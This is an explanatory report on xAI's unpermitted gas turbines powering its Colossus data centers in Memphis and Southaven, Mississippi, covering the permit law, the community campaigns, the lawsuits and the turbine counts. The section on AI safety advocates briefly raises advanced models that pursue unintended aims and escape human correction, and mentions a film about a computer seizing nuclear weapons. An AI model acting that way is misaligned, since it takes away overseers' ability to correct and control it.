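# The xAI Colossus gas turbine dispute in Memphis as a test of alliances between AI safety advocates and local opponents

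## What the dispute is about and why it matters to AI safety advocates

The Memphis gas turbine dispute is about how xAI, the artificial intelligence company Elon Musk founded in 2023, generates electricity for its Colossus data centers on the Tennessee-Mississippi border, which it has used to train its Grok AI models. Since 2024, xAI has run dozens of natural gas turbines to power them, many without an air permit. The parties agree that these permits were missing but disagree about whether the law required them. Residents, the civil rights organization NAACP and environmental lawyers argue that the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, required xAI to get permits before it installed the turbines. xAI has relied on exemptions for portable equipment, and Mississippi's environmental regulator sided with the company.

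### The three sites and their owner

Colossus 1, the older data center, is in a former Electrolux appliance factory on Paul R. Lowry Road in South Memphis. According to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, Musk has said that a new building could have taken up to two years, so xAI looked for an empty factory. Construction began in April 2024, according to satellite images in *Colossus 1* (2026), an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data center directory. The site is about two miles from Boxtown, a neighborhood that freed slaves established in 1863, as Cardoso Llach recounts in *The Mississippi Colossus* (2025). Steel mills and power plants had moved into the area long before xAI did.

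Colossus 2, the larger data center, is in the Whitehaven area of Memphis, just north of the state line. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2's computing hardware could draw up to about 946 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts, though that figure is an average rather than a maximum. The Colossus 2 estimate is also rough. Epoch AI expects its figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which here means between about 680 and 1,320 megawatts.

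Much of that power comes from the Southaven plant, a group of gas turbines across the border in Mississippi. According to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, xAI bought the site of a former Duke Energy power plant and sends the electricity to Colossus 2 over its own lines. On paper, the owner is a subsidiary called MZX Tech. Because the turbines are in Mississippi and the computers are in Tennessee, they have different regulators.

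All three sites now belong to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its stock market listing, describes the merger as one between "entities under common control", since Musk ran both companies before it and still does. The filing also uses the name Colossus II for data centers in Southaven as well as Memphis, which can confuse anyone comparing it with press reports. SpaceX renamed the business SpaceXAI. In October 2026 Musk said he would rename it again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump began pushing the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Reuters reported in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The NAACP's lawsuit is against the company under its original name, xAI.

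xAI is no longer the only company computing there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists three users of the larger data center: xAI, the coding-software company Cursor, and Anthropic, a rival AI developer that also rents the whole of Colossus 1.

### Why a data center brings its own turbines

A customer this large would normally wait for the local utility to extend its lines and substations, or for someone to build a conventional power plant. The grid could not deliver enough electricity on xAI's schedule, so the company brought in turbines on trailers.

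Colossus 1 could draw more power than the grid supplied. In May 2025 the site was getting 150 megawatts from the grid and had asked for 150 more, according to a document from the city's utility that Cleanview cites. Epoch AI estimates that three months earlier the site's chips could already draw 278 megawatts. Even if that estimate is 1.4 times too high, the chips could draw about 200 megawatts, not counting cooling.

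Waiting would also have been expensive. Scientific American published an estimate from Cleanview's analysts that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a month's delay for 946 megawatts would cost roughly $800 million to $950 million in revenue. The estimate is industry-wide, not xAI's own, and it counts revenue rather than profit, but it suggests why a company might treat a permit process lasting many months as a serious cost.

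Portable turbines are faster to set up, but they release their waste heat unused. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to generate more electricity and can be about 1.5 times as efficient. Daniel Cohan, an environmental engineer at Rice University, told the magazine that using portable turbines is a "quick and dirty approach" that burns more gas and releases more pollution than necessary.

Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have put the second set of turbines in Mississippi to get faster approval. Epoch AI infers this from the location and timing, and cites no statement from the company to support it.

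### What a gas turbine emits

A gas turbine burns natural gas in compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins the blades that turn the generator. The heat makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides, or NOx. Gas that burns incompletely leaves some formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The exhaust also carries fine particles that can travel deep into the lungs.

Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and can worsen asthma. They also help form smog. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and an oxygen atom, which joins an oxygen molecule from the air to make ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The nitric oxide would soon destroy the ozone, but vapors from fuels, solvents and trees turn the nitric oxide back into nitrogen dioxide as they break down, so ozone builds up. Heat and strong sun speed the process, which makes a Mid-South summer close to ideal for it. Because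 the chemistry takes hours, ozone often peaks miles downwind, while people near the fence get more of the particles, formaldehyde and nitrogen oxides.

Selective catalytic reduction can remove most of the nitrogen oxides. The operator sprays ammonia into the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst, a surface on which the ammonia and nitrogen oxides react to form nitrogen and water. The equipment adds cost and bulk, and it does little about formaldehyde, which needs a different catalyst. Formaldehyde matters to opponents of the Southaven plant, who allege that it emits 47 tons of the chemical a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

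### What an air permit requires

An air permit is official permission to build or run a source of air pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, a company must get a permit before it starts building a large source. It first calculates how much the whole site could emit in a year at full capacity. If the total passes a threshold, usually 250 tons of a single pollutant for a plant of this kind, the site counts as a major source. The company must then show that its emissions will not push local air pollution above federal health standards, and it must install the best available pollution controls, which for large turbines often means selective catalytic reduction. The public can comment on a draft permit before the regulator issues the final one. The owner also needs an operating permit, which requires it to monitor and report its emissions.

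The order of these steps matters because controls are easier to include in a plant's design than to add later, and residents who object to a plant have little leverage once it is running.

Whether the turbines exceed the threshold depends on what counts as the source. The NAACP's original complaint described at least 27 turbines at Southaven that together could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, as Stan reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026). That total is nearly seven times the threshold, but it averages about 63 tons per turbine, which is far below it. xAI's opponents say that dozens of turbines feeding one data center are one power plant. Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permits because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The exemption for temporary sources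 recurs throughout the dispute.

William Jerome, an alderman in Southaven, summarized the company's position for Scientific American: "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal." A federal judge has since disagreed. On October 30, 2026, she let the NAACP's lawsuit proceed, and the Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* reported that she found the construction "likely violated" state air rules. The ruling is not a final judgment that anyone broke the law. xAI has meanwhile obtained a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the same site, which the state's permit board upheld in November, as Ireland reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (2026).

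### Who AI safety advocates are, and why Memphis might concern them

AI safety advocates are people and groups whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They worry, for example, that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or that humans could lose control of a model that pursues aims its developers never intended and cannot correct. Some are researchers at universities, nonprofits or AI companies, while others campaign for regulation or a pause in development. Much of their effort goes into getting frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, to make safety commitments. These are public promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, report the results and hold back when the results are bad.

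Concerns about AI safety have little to do with asthma. The local opponents in Memphis and Southaven object to what the power plant emits, and the exhaust would be the same if Grok were the safest model in the world. The minister Heber Brown, quoted by Cardoso Llach, made a version of this point when he said that the emissions do not change whether Grok is drawing cats in rock bands or writing racist posts. Likewise, a dangerous model would be no less dangerous if it had been trained on solar power. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the Southaven plant, helped found a neighborhood coalition against its noise and pollution and put up three air monitors at her house. She told Scientific American that she is not against AI or Musk, whose fans once included her son.

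One reason for a safety advocate to care about a permit in Mississippi is what it might reveal about the developer. Safety commitments are mostly voluntary, and most of the evidence on whether a company keeps them is inside the company. Air permits are an older kind of rule, with public records, outside enforcement and thresholds in tons. If a developer in a hurry cuts corners on air permits, that is some evidence about how it will treat voluntary commitments under the same pressure. The strength of that evidence is debatable. A company that is careless about turbines might still be careful about models, and a regulator had told xAI that it needed no permit.

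The other reason is political. Frontier AI models are trained at particular sites, and people live near them. KeShaun Pearson, president of the group Memphis Community Against Pollution, wants a moratorium on new data centers, and some safety advocates want AI development to slow down or stop. Their motives differ, but a halt to construction would give each of them part of what they want. Cardoso Llach relays a criticism by the linguist Emily Bender that researchers working under the banner of AI safety mostly avoid AI's social and environmental effects. Bender is an opponent of the field and was criticizing it in general, so her remark doesn't establish what safety advocates did in Memphis.

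The episode raises two questions: what it shows about how frontier developers behave, and whether AI safety advocates worked with the local opponents, or should have.

Memphis is a good place to ask these questions because the case is unusually concrete. Most arguments about AI's environmental impact concern a whole industry's electricity use, where no single company is responsible and no particular law is at stake. This dispute involves one company and a specific legal claim that a court can decide. It is also directly linked to frontier AI, because xAI moved Grok's training to Colossus 2, which the disputed turbines power. When the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's suit, it argued that cutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security, and a Pentagon official swore that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models fit for national-security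 work. The focus on one company also limits the test, since xAI may not be typical.

### Timeline

- **April 2024:** Work begins on Colossus 1 in the former Electrolux factory.
- **September 2024:** Colossus 1 starts up, four months after the first portable generators arrived, by Cleanview's account.
- **July 2025:** Shelby County permits 15 turbines at Colossus 1; Mississippi's regulator tells xAI that its Southaven turbines need no permits.
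- **February 2, 2026:** SpaceX acquires xAI.
- **April 2026:** The NAACP sues, alleging that xAI installed turbines at Southaven without permits from August 2025.
- **May 6, 2026:** Anthropic announces that it will use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity.
- **June 2026:** The Justice Department moves to intervene on xAI's side.
- **July 30, 2026:** Mississippi agrees to let 13 turbines run past their 12-month limit, until the end of the year.
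- **October 30, 2026:** Judge Debra Brown refuses to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit.
- **November 9–10, 2026:** Mississippi's permit board upholds the permit for 41 permanent turbines at Southaven.

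## The first turbines in South Memphis and the campaign against them

Most people in Memphis, including many elected representatives, learned about Colossus 1 from the news in June 2024. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, had courted xAI that spring. Wittenberg (2025) reported in *‘How come I can’t breathe?’* that the chamber's president, Ted Townsend, and the head of Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city's utility, signed nondisclosure agreements with the company and helped it plan the project in private. They pointed it to the empty Electrolux factory, which had a gas connection and a substation that could supply 8 megawatts immediately. The utility also agreed to support xAI's request for 150 megawatts. The city council and the county commission took no part in these talks. Neither did the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company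 that supplies the Memphis utility, although any request above 100 megawatts needs the board's approval.

City council member Yolanda Cooper-Sutton first heard of the project on the evening news, according to *Musk Mucking Up Memphis* (Kordon, 2026). No public body had to vote on it because, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, the site was already zoned for industry and xAI didn't ask for tax incentives, which would have triggered a public review.

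xAI built fast. On September 2, 2024, Musk announced that the computer was online and that the job had taken 122 days from start to finish. Counting back, that puts the start in early May, about a month before the public announcement (Epoch AI's satellite images suggest April). The company has since written, in a passage Kordon quotes, that it "questioned everything, removed whatever was unnecessary" and finished in four months.

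The grid connection took longer. TVA's board did not approve the 150 megawatts until November 2024, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned online brief that quotes many of the public filings. xAI made up the shortfall with gas turbines. It had at least 18 on the site by August 2024, with a capacity of about 100 megawatts, and 35 by the end of March 2025, with a capacity of more than 420 megawatts. At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk described "trailer after trailer of generators" along one side of the building.

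Wittenberg reported that none of the 35 turbines had an air permit or the pollution controls that federal rules typically require. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit that represents many of the local opponents, estimated that together they emitted 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. It based the estimate on manufacturers' specifications, not measurements at the site.

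### The 364-day argument

xAI's justification was that the turbines were temporary. In August 2024 a person close to the company told the Daily Memphian that xAI could run them "by right for 364 days". Shannon Lynn, the environmental consultant on xAI's permit application, gave the fullest public version in a chamber of commerce webinar in April 2025. "Temporary sources can be in place for up to 364 days a year", he said, and need no permit. The hosts introduced Lynn as an expert on environmental compliance, and he didn't mention that he worked for xAI.

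The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, took the same view. In August 2024 it wrote that it "does not currently have authority regarding those mobile gas burning turbines", and that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agreed. Earlier that month, the department's director, Michelle Taylor, had asked the EPA for a statement that such turbines needed no local "Title V permit" in their first 364 days, adding that this "would be advantageous to all parties concerned". As Wittenberg quotes it, her request left out the construction permit, since Title V covers only the operating permit.

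The EPA's own written view was less definite. In November 2024, one of its regional air directors told Taylor that the agency understood the turbines would stop running within a few months, but that it would formally review the question and needed more information about the turbines.

The timing of the officials' view matters because a company that relies on a regulator's advice is in a better position than one that acts first and gets the advice afterwards. Townsend said the health department "was involved from day one". Taylor said her office learned of the turbines in July 2024, when the SELC asked for a copy of the permit. The county's reply to that request supports Taylor, since the county found no permit applications for the address and no notes of any meeting about xAI. If she is right, xAI installed its first turbines before the agency responsible for permits had considered them.

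### The opponents' answer

On August 26, 2024, four community and environmental groups and the SELC wrote to Taylor to argue that the exemption did not exist. The Clean Air Act distinguishes stationary sources, such as power plants, from nonroad engines, such as those in bulldozers and lawn mowers. A stationary source generally needs a permit for its site, but a nonroad engine does not, because its manufacturer must certify that the model meets federal emission standards. Some portable generators count as nonroad engines if they stay in one place for less than a year, which seems to be where the 364 days came from.

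Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues (2024), in *xAI’s Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*, argued that large turbines can never be in this category. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. The Clean Air Act's definition of a nonroad engine excludes any engine that is subject to the New Source Performance Standards, the EPA's national emission limits for new industrial equipment.
2. Those standards apply to turbines that can burn more than 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour. The EPA's definition of a stationary turbine includes one on a trailer, as long as it doesn't propel itself while it works.
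3. xAI's turbines were well over that size. The four larger ones produced 16 megawatts each and burned about 9,630 Btu per kilowatt-hour, which comes to about 154 million Btu an hour. The signers could not identify the 14 smaller ones, but if press reports of 2.5 megawatts each were right, they burned about 24 million.

On this reading, a turbine is a stationary source from the first day, however long it stays, and Shelby County's rules require a permit before anyone installs one. The signers found no local exemption for temporary stationary sources. They asked the department to order xAI to shut the turbines down until it had a permit, as the department had done in 2021 with a cotton gin operating without one.

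This argument is strong because it follows from the definitions and doesn't require judging xAI's intentions. Wittenberg asked two former EPA officials with no part in the case, and both agreed with the conclusion. John Walke is a former agency lawyer who now works for an environmental group, and Bruce Buckheit once ran the EPA's air enforcement division. "You don't just get that first year for free," Buckheit said. He also pointed out that xAI planned to keep seven of the turbines permanently, so even by the company's own account those seven were not temporary.

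As of May 2025, neither the county nor xAI had offered a legal argument in reply. The county gave one in July, declaring that the turbines were nonroad engines. According to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, the opponents then complained that the county, when quoting the federal definition, had left out the part that excludes engines covered by the performance standards.

### How many turbines were running

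For almost a year the public had no reliable count of the turbines. In the summer of 2024, utility and chamber officials suggested there were 18. xAI's permit application of January 2025 listed 15. At the end of March, environmental groups flew over the site and photographed 35.

Mayor Paul Young defended the company, saying that only 15 turbines were running and the rest were for backup. In late April the groups flew another plane over the site, this time with thermal cameras, and found 33 turbines giving off significant heat. The images come from one flight, so they don't show how often xAI ran all 33 or how hard it ran them. But a turbine that is off has no reason to be hot, so about twice as many were running during the flight as the mayor had said. By then the total number on the site was no longer in dispute. Lynn said in his webinar that xAI would keep seven turbines and remove the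 other 28, a total of 35.

Young did not respond to Wittenberg's interview request, and xAI did not answer ProPublica's questions about the number of turbines. The reporting does not establish whether the mayor was repeating something the company had told him.

### The notice, the permit and the appeal

On June 17, 2025, the NAACP, represented by the SELC, notified xAI that it intended to sue. The Clean Air Act requires private parties to give 60 days' notice before such a suit. Patrick Anderson, an SELC lawyer, said that turbines had no 364-day exemption and that more than 364 days had passed anyway, as Sainz (2025) reported in *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis*. xAI replied that the turbines were "operating in compliance with all applicable laws". When the NAACP sued in April 2026, it targeted the plant in Southaven.

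Two weeks after the notice, on July 2, the health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The department had received about 1,700 public comments on the application and did not publicly explain its decision, according to ProPublica. The permit covers up to 247 megawatts of generation and requires selective catalytic reduction. It expires on January 2, 2027, according to *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025).

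The limits are far below what the SELC thought the uncontrolled turbines were emitting. Over any 12 months, xAI may emit 87 tons of nitrogen oxides, 94 tons of carbon monoxide, 73 tons of particles and 9.8 tons of formaldehyde, according to the news report *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*. The Greater Memphis Chamber emphasized that the exhaust could contain only 2 parts per million of nitrogen oxides, 92% less than the EPA's limit. The formaldehyde limit leaves xAI just under 10 tons a year of a single hazardous pollutant, the threshold at which federal law classes a site as a major source and applies stricter rules.

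Opponents continued to contest the turbines that the permit left out. Belanger reported that images showed 24 turbines on the site when the county issued the permit. On July 16 the SELC appealed to the county's Air Pollution Control Board on behalf of the NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green, a Memphis environmental justice group. According to the NAACP (2025), the SELC argued mainly that turbines this large could not be nonroad engines and that the county had issued the wrong kind of permit, because it treated the data center as a new, minor source of pollution when a large power plant was already running there. The opponents calculated that 11 turbines outside the permit could emit at least 560 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, more than twice the 250-ton threshold for a major source.

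The board heard the case on December 15, 2025, in a seven-hour session at the University of Memphis. Six people from each side could speak. According to the Memphis Flyer, nobody had submitted a comment card in favor of xAI, so the chairman called on people whose names the company had supplied, including an xAI manager. A lawyer for the company told the board that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud". The county's lawyer said the EPA had told the health department in several discussions that no permits were necessary.

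The board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one. xAI had already removed the temporary turbines, which helped its case, according to the Tri-State Defender, as did the majority's view that the rules were poorly defined. *xAI Colossus Memphis* attributes the dismissal solely to mootness, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute to decide. Amanda Garcia, the SELC's lead lawyer on the case, called it "a dismissal without consideration of the law on the merits". On either account, the vote is weak evidence that xAI's turbines had been legal.

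xAI told the local television station WREG that it had decommissioned every temporary turbine at the Electrolux site and was running only the turbines its permit allowed. An SELC lawyer told Scientific American that the temporary turbines disappeared around the time similar ones began appearing in Mississippi. If they were the same turbines, the Memphis campaign moved some of the pollution to Mississippi.

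### What the EPA said in January 2026

On January 15, 2026, one month after the board's vote, the EPA published new emission standards for gas turbines. The standards were a national regulation, though some opponents described them as a ruling on xAI. The agency did agree with the opponents on the question the board had avoided.

The EPA wrote that turbines mounted on vehicles "continue to be subject to" its performance standards, as they had been under the two earlier versions of the rule, and that it had never regulated turbines as nonroad engines. On this point it restated existing law. The clearest sign is that the agency had called the lack of an exemption for temporary turbines "anomalous" and asked the public whether to create one, which it would have had no reason to do if one already existed. The EPA decided against a full exemption because no nonroad emission standards exist for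 turbines and the change "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all".

Other parts of the rule were new, and most of them help companies in xAI's position. The EPA created a category for temporary turbines, which can stay at one site for up to 24 months with little paperwork. They must emit no more than 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides, a limit most trailer-mounted turbines can meet without selective catalytic reduction. Manufacturers rated the models at Colossus 1 at between 9 and 25 parts per million, so they might well have qualified. But a company can't restart the 24 months by moving a turbine around the site or replacing it with another temporary one, and a turbine that stays longer loses its temporary status retroactively from the first day.

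A turbine in the new category is still a stationary source, so it can still need a permit, depending on how much the whole site could emit and on state and local rules. But the EPA encouraged states to simplify permits for small sites, and it noted that emissions lasting less than 24 months can be left out of part of the review for large ones. It also included an exemption for all portable turbines that would apply if it ever adopts nonroad standards for them. Trinity Consultants, an environmental consultancy, advises clients in its guide *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* that the exemption is unavailable until then. The rule supported the opponents' legal point, but it also weakened limits on nitrogen oxides more generally, as Wittenberg (2026) noted in *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*.

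The advice that Shelby County says it received remains unexplained. If EPA staff told the county that temporary turbines needed no permits, they contradicted their own agency's regulations. That would make the county's conduct easier to excuse, and xAI's too, at least from August 2024, but it would not make the turbines legal. The SELC asked the county board to bring its policy into line with the rule, and the NAACP published the SELC's summary that companies "are not — and have never been — allowed" to run such turbines without a permit. *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation of the Southaven plant by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, reported that the EPA declined to answer questions about xAI's turbines and referred the newsroom to local authorities.

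### Who the opponents are

The campaign in Memphis was strong from the start because many of its members had campaigned like this before. The neighborhood of Boxtown is named for the railroad boxcars its first residents scrapped to build their homes. Memphis promised city utilities when it annexed Boxtown, but many homes still had no running water or sewers in the 1970s. More than 90% of people in Boxtown's ZIP code are Black, the median household income is about $36,000, and more than 17 industrial sites there report toxic releases to the EPA.

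In 2021 Valero and Plains All American Pipeline canceled the Byhalia pipeline, which would have carried crude oil through the area. Justin Pearson, who now represents Boxtown in the state legislature, had led residents' protests against it. Memphis Community Against Pollution, which he co-founded and his brother KeShaun runs, grew out of those protests. Both of their grandmothers died of cancer in their sixties, and KeShaun Pearson blames pollution, though nobody can trace an individual cancer to a particular factory. The neighborhood had another success in the spring of 2025, when a plant that sterilized medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a carcinogen, closed after years of complaints.

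Several other groups joined the campaign against xAI. The SELC did the legal work and paid for flights over the site, and the NAACP brought national recognition. Young, Gifted & Green and two branches of the Sierra Club signed the first letter to the county. Tigers Against Pollution, a student group, marched on the health department. Protect Our Aquifer, which defends the city's groundwater, focused on the water the data center would need for cooling.

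Opponents of the turbines made different demands. At a public hearing in April 2025, residents held up inhalers and asked the county to deny the permit and shut down every turbine. LaTricea Adams, who runs Young, Gifted & Green, wanted xAI to use as much solar power as possible. Protect Our Aquifer wanted the company to cool its computers with treated wastewater instead of drinking water. KeShaun Pearson also objected to how xAI had arrived, saying that it refused to meet residents and that an ice cream seller without a permit would have to close.

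The campaigners got part of what they wanted. The unpermitted turbines left the site, and the 15 that replaced them have modern controls. xAI also announced an 88-acre solar farm next to Colossus 1, though Anthropocene Alliance's *How Memphians are holding xAI accountable* (2026) puts its likely output at only about 30 megawatts. In August 2026 the city council gave initial approval to a temporary pause on new data centers.

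It is hard to say how much of this the campaign caused. xAI had always called most of the turbines temporary, and it now has two substations that can supply up to 300 megawatts from the grid, so it might have removed them anyway. The permit application is better evidence of the campaign's influence. In January 2025, after months of pressure, xAI applied for a permit for turbines it had been running without one and intended to keep. The opponents did not win a penalty against xAI, a county ruling that it had broken the law, or the removal of all the turbines. In March 2026 Pearson said 13 were still active.

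### What they say about AI

The local opponents talk much more about air quality than about AI. When an interviewer for the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Promise of “The Peace of Plenty”* asked KeShaun Pearson whether the fight had changed his view of AI, he said that nobody had ever asked him that. He called the technology "overhyped" and "not intelligence", and doubted that it had solved anything. He also called AI a great idea that needed much more ethical development, and complained that nobody was regulating it.

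A safety advocate could agree with the last complaint but would reject most of the rest. People who worry about catastrophic harm think that AI systems are becoming very capable, while Pearson thinks that companies exaggerate what the systems can do. The profile comes closer to the safety advocates' concern when its writer traces the name Colossus to a 1970 film in which a defense computer seizes control of the world's nuclear weapons. Pearson gives no sign in the interview of sharing that concern.

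In the autumn of 2025, Pearson raised broader objections about power and money on the technology podcast Computer Says Maybe, where he appeared with campaigners from Louisiana and Arizona. He pointed out that the Defense Department had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million while its turbines polluted Memphis, and asked why the money going into data centers could not pay for housing and public transit. He described putting data centers in the Black neighborhoods where earlier officials and lenders had concentrated heavy industry as "digital redlining." He also rejected the idea that technology will save people regardless of who controls it.

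Others in the coalition are more comfortable with the industry. Adams praised Google's data center in West Memphis, Arkansas, where the company is building 600 megawatts of solar power and a large battery. She said Google had "delivered on the demands that we had for xAI". Sarah Houston, who directs Protect Our Aquifer, advises other communities to have a list of demands ready before a data center arrives. Neither position requires AI development to slow down, since a company with enough solar panels and wastewater could meet these demands and train its models just as fast.

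### What supporters promised and what the city got

The project's supporters made a serious economic case. Memphis is a poor city with a shrinking population, and the chamber expected a $12 billion investment to turn it into a technology hub called the "Digital Delta". The chamber forecast 500 well-paid jobs, and xAI estimated that its taxes would exceed $100 million a year by 2026. Memphis usually attracts large employers with deep tax cuts, but Mayor Young said that xAI had received no tax incentives or public money. He argued that the choice was about investing in neighborhoods "that have waited far too long", not about choosing between the environment and the economy.

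Bobby White, the chamber's head of government affairs, argued that the company had followed the existing rules and that critics who disliked the result should work to change the policy. That is a fair point about the factory's zoning and the lack of a public vote, but it is weaker about the turbines, because opponents complained that the county had failed to apply rules that already existed.

In June 2025 the chamber damaged its own case by sending postcards to homes near the site with the logos of nine public agencies that it said had "regulatory oversight and authority" over the data center. When ProPublica checked with the agencies, two of them, including the city's utility, replied that they had no such authority. Only two of the nine had clear oversight of air quality and public health. White said he had used the word "regulatory" loosely.

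Several of the benefits are real. xAI paid for the substations, and the chamber says the company uses Tesla Megapack batteries to ease strain on the grid at peak times. The city adopted an ordinance that reserves 25% of the property tax from xAI's facilities, up to $100 million, for projects in nearby ZIP codes. Only 1% is set aside for environmental work. The company also promised repairs and new athletic fields at four public schools.

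The number of jobs is harder to judge. The chamber's figure of 500 was a forecast. Pearson said on the podcast that there were about 15 or 20 permanent local jobs, mostly in cleaning and security, and that builders from Texas had done the construction, but he gave no source for these claims.

The water plant is the clearest failure so far. xAI promised an $80 million facility to clean wastewater from the city's treatment works for cooling Colossus 1, with some left over for TVA's gas plant and a steel mill. Houston's group had campaigned for the plant and expected it to reduce pumping from the city's aquifer by 9%, and by 30% at the nearest wellfield. It was due to open at the end of 2026, but xAI stopped construction with the plant partly built. Houston told the city council that finishing it would cost another $100 million.

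Memphis had never obtained a binding agreement. Doug McGowen, the head of the utility, told the council that he had learned of the pause "at the same time as everyone else" and that work might restart in the first quarter of 2027. Scientific American reported that the city attorney acknowledged under questioning that the city was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership". Council member Jeff Warren said that xAI could have built its facilities in ways that spared the city's water but hadn't "because they're in a race against time".

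## The Southaven power plant across the state line

Three weeks after Shelby County permitted 15 turbines at Colossus 1, xAI wrote to a different regulator about a second group. These would stand on Stanton Road in Southaven, Mississippi, and power Colossus 2 on Tulane Road in Memphis. xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech owns both properties, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

State and local agencies issue most air permits, and a plant's location determines which agency is responsible. Because the plant is in Southaven, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) made the decision. Shelby County had no authority over the plant, although many county residents live within a few miles of it. In the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI's personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026), LaTricea Adams of Young, Gifted & Green complained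 that Memphis "was never given a seat at the table".

### The regulator's letter

MDEQ answered in four days. On July 29, Whitlock (2025), the head of its air division, told xAI in *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* that a state rule exempted the turbines from permits. He set two conditions, both based on what xAI had told him. Every turbine had to stay on a flatbed trailer, and none could stay at the site for 12 months or more. xAI had described the turbines as a stopgap while it built a separate permanent plant.

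The letter gives no number or size for the turbines, so it sets no cap. It cites only Mississippi's rule and does not discuss the federal definitions that opponents in Memphis had relied on. But Whitlock "implores" xAI to limit nitrogen oxides and fine particles, given the existing air quality in DeSoto County, and asks what extra controls the company will use.

xAI's first three turbines arrived on August 1, three days after the letter. This time the company had asked first, which by the county's account it had not done in South Memphis.

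xAI then kept adding turbines without telling the state in advance, Rozier (2026) reported in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. MDEQ said in May 2026 that xAI had no duty to notify it. When Mississippi Today asked whether the number of turbines was limited, the agency said it was "evaluating the situation". It had also kept its position in January, when the EPA restated that such turbines can need permits. A spokesperson told Floodlight that nothing in the federal rule changed Mississippi's determination.

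### How many turbines

In January 2026 xAI said it was running 27 turbines for Colossus 2. The public learned of later additions mainly from emails. Through a records request, the SELC obtained correspondence between MDEQ and xAI's consultant, Trinity Consultants, and gave it to WIRED. The correspondence showed that xAI had installed 19 more turbines between late March and early May, for a total of 46 (Taft, 2026, *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit*). In July Reuters found 59 turbines in regulators' correspondence, most of them in Southaven, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the end of August the company announced its first retirements, saying it had shut down 11 turbines (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*).

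The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement between the state and MZX Tech, provided a fuller record on July 30, 2026. Its appendix lists every temporary turbine with its rated capacity and the date xAI added it, so readers can check the earlier figures. The last two columns below are totals from that list.

| Date | Reported figure | Source of the reported figure | On site, by the state's list | Capacity (MW) |
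|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | Rozier | 18 | 405 |
| January 2026 | 27 | xAI, quoted by Stanciuc | 27 | 576 |
| May 2026 | 33 | NAACP court motion, in Scientific American | at least 45 | at least 1,081 |
| May 12, 2026 | 46 | Emails to MDEQ, in Taft | 58 | 1,461 |
| June 2026 | 60 | MDEQ, in Scientific American | 60 | 1,506 |
| July 14, 2026 | 59 | Emails found by Reuters, in Stanciuc | 67 | 1,716 |
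| July 15, 2026 | 69 | MDEQ, in Scientific American | 69 | 1,776 |
| August 31, 2026 | 11 shut down | xAI, quoted by Bennett | 58 | 1,486 |

xAI's January figure was correct when the company gave it. The discrepancy came later, because xAI added 42 turbines between March 24 and July 15 without publicly updating the number. It did send the state inventories from time to time, so MDEQ knew more than the public did. Reporters and opponents were usually weeks behind. The NAACP's complaint of April 14 described at least 27 turbines, and by then the site had 37. On the day WIRED reported 46, it had 58.

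These counts include every turbine on the site, whether or not it was running. In late January Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the plant and found 15 of the 27 in operation. Public records showed that xAI had used at least 18 of them since November. None of the 69 temporary turbines ever had an air permit.

### When the 12 months ran out

The first turbines reached their time limit on August 1, 2026. Two days earlier, the state agreed to let 13 turbines run until December 31. xAI had asked for more time because supply problems had delayed the permanent plant. Seven of the 13 date from August 2025 and gained between four and five months, while the other six gained about a month or less. MDEQ declined to give Mississippi Today any explanation beyond the order itself.

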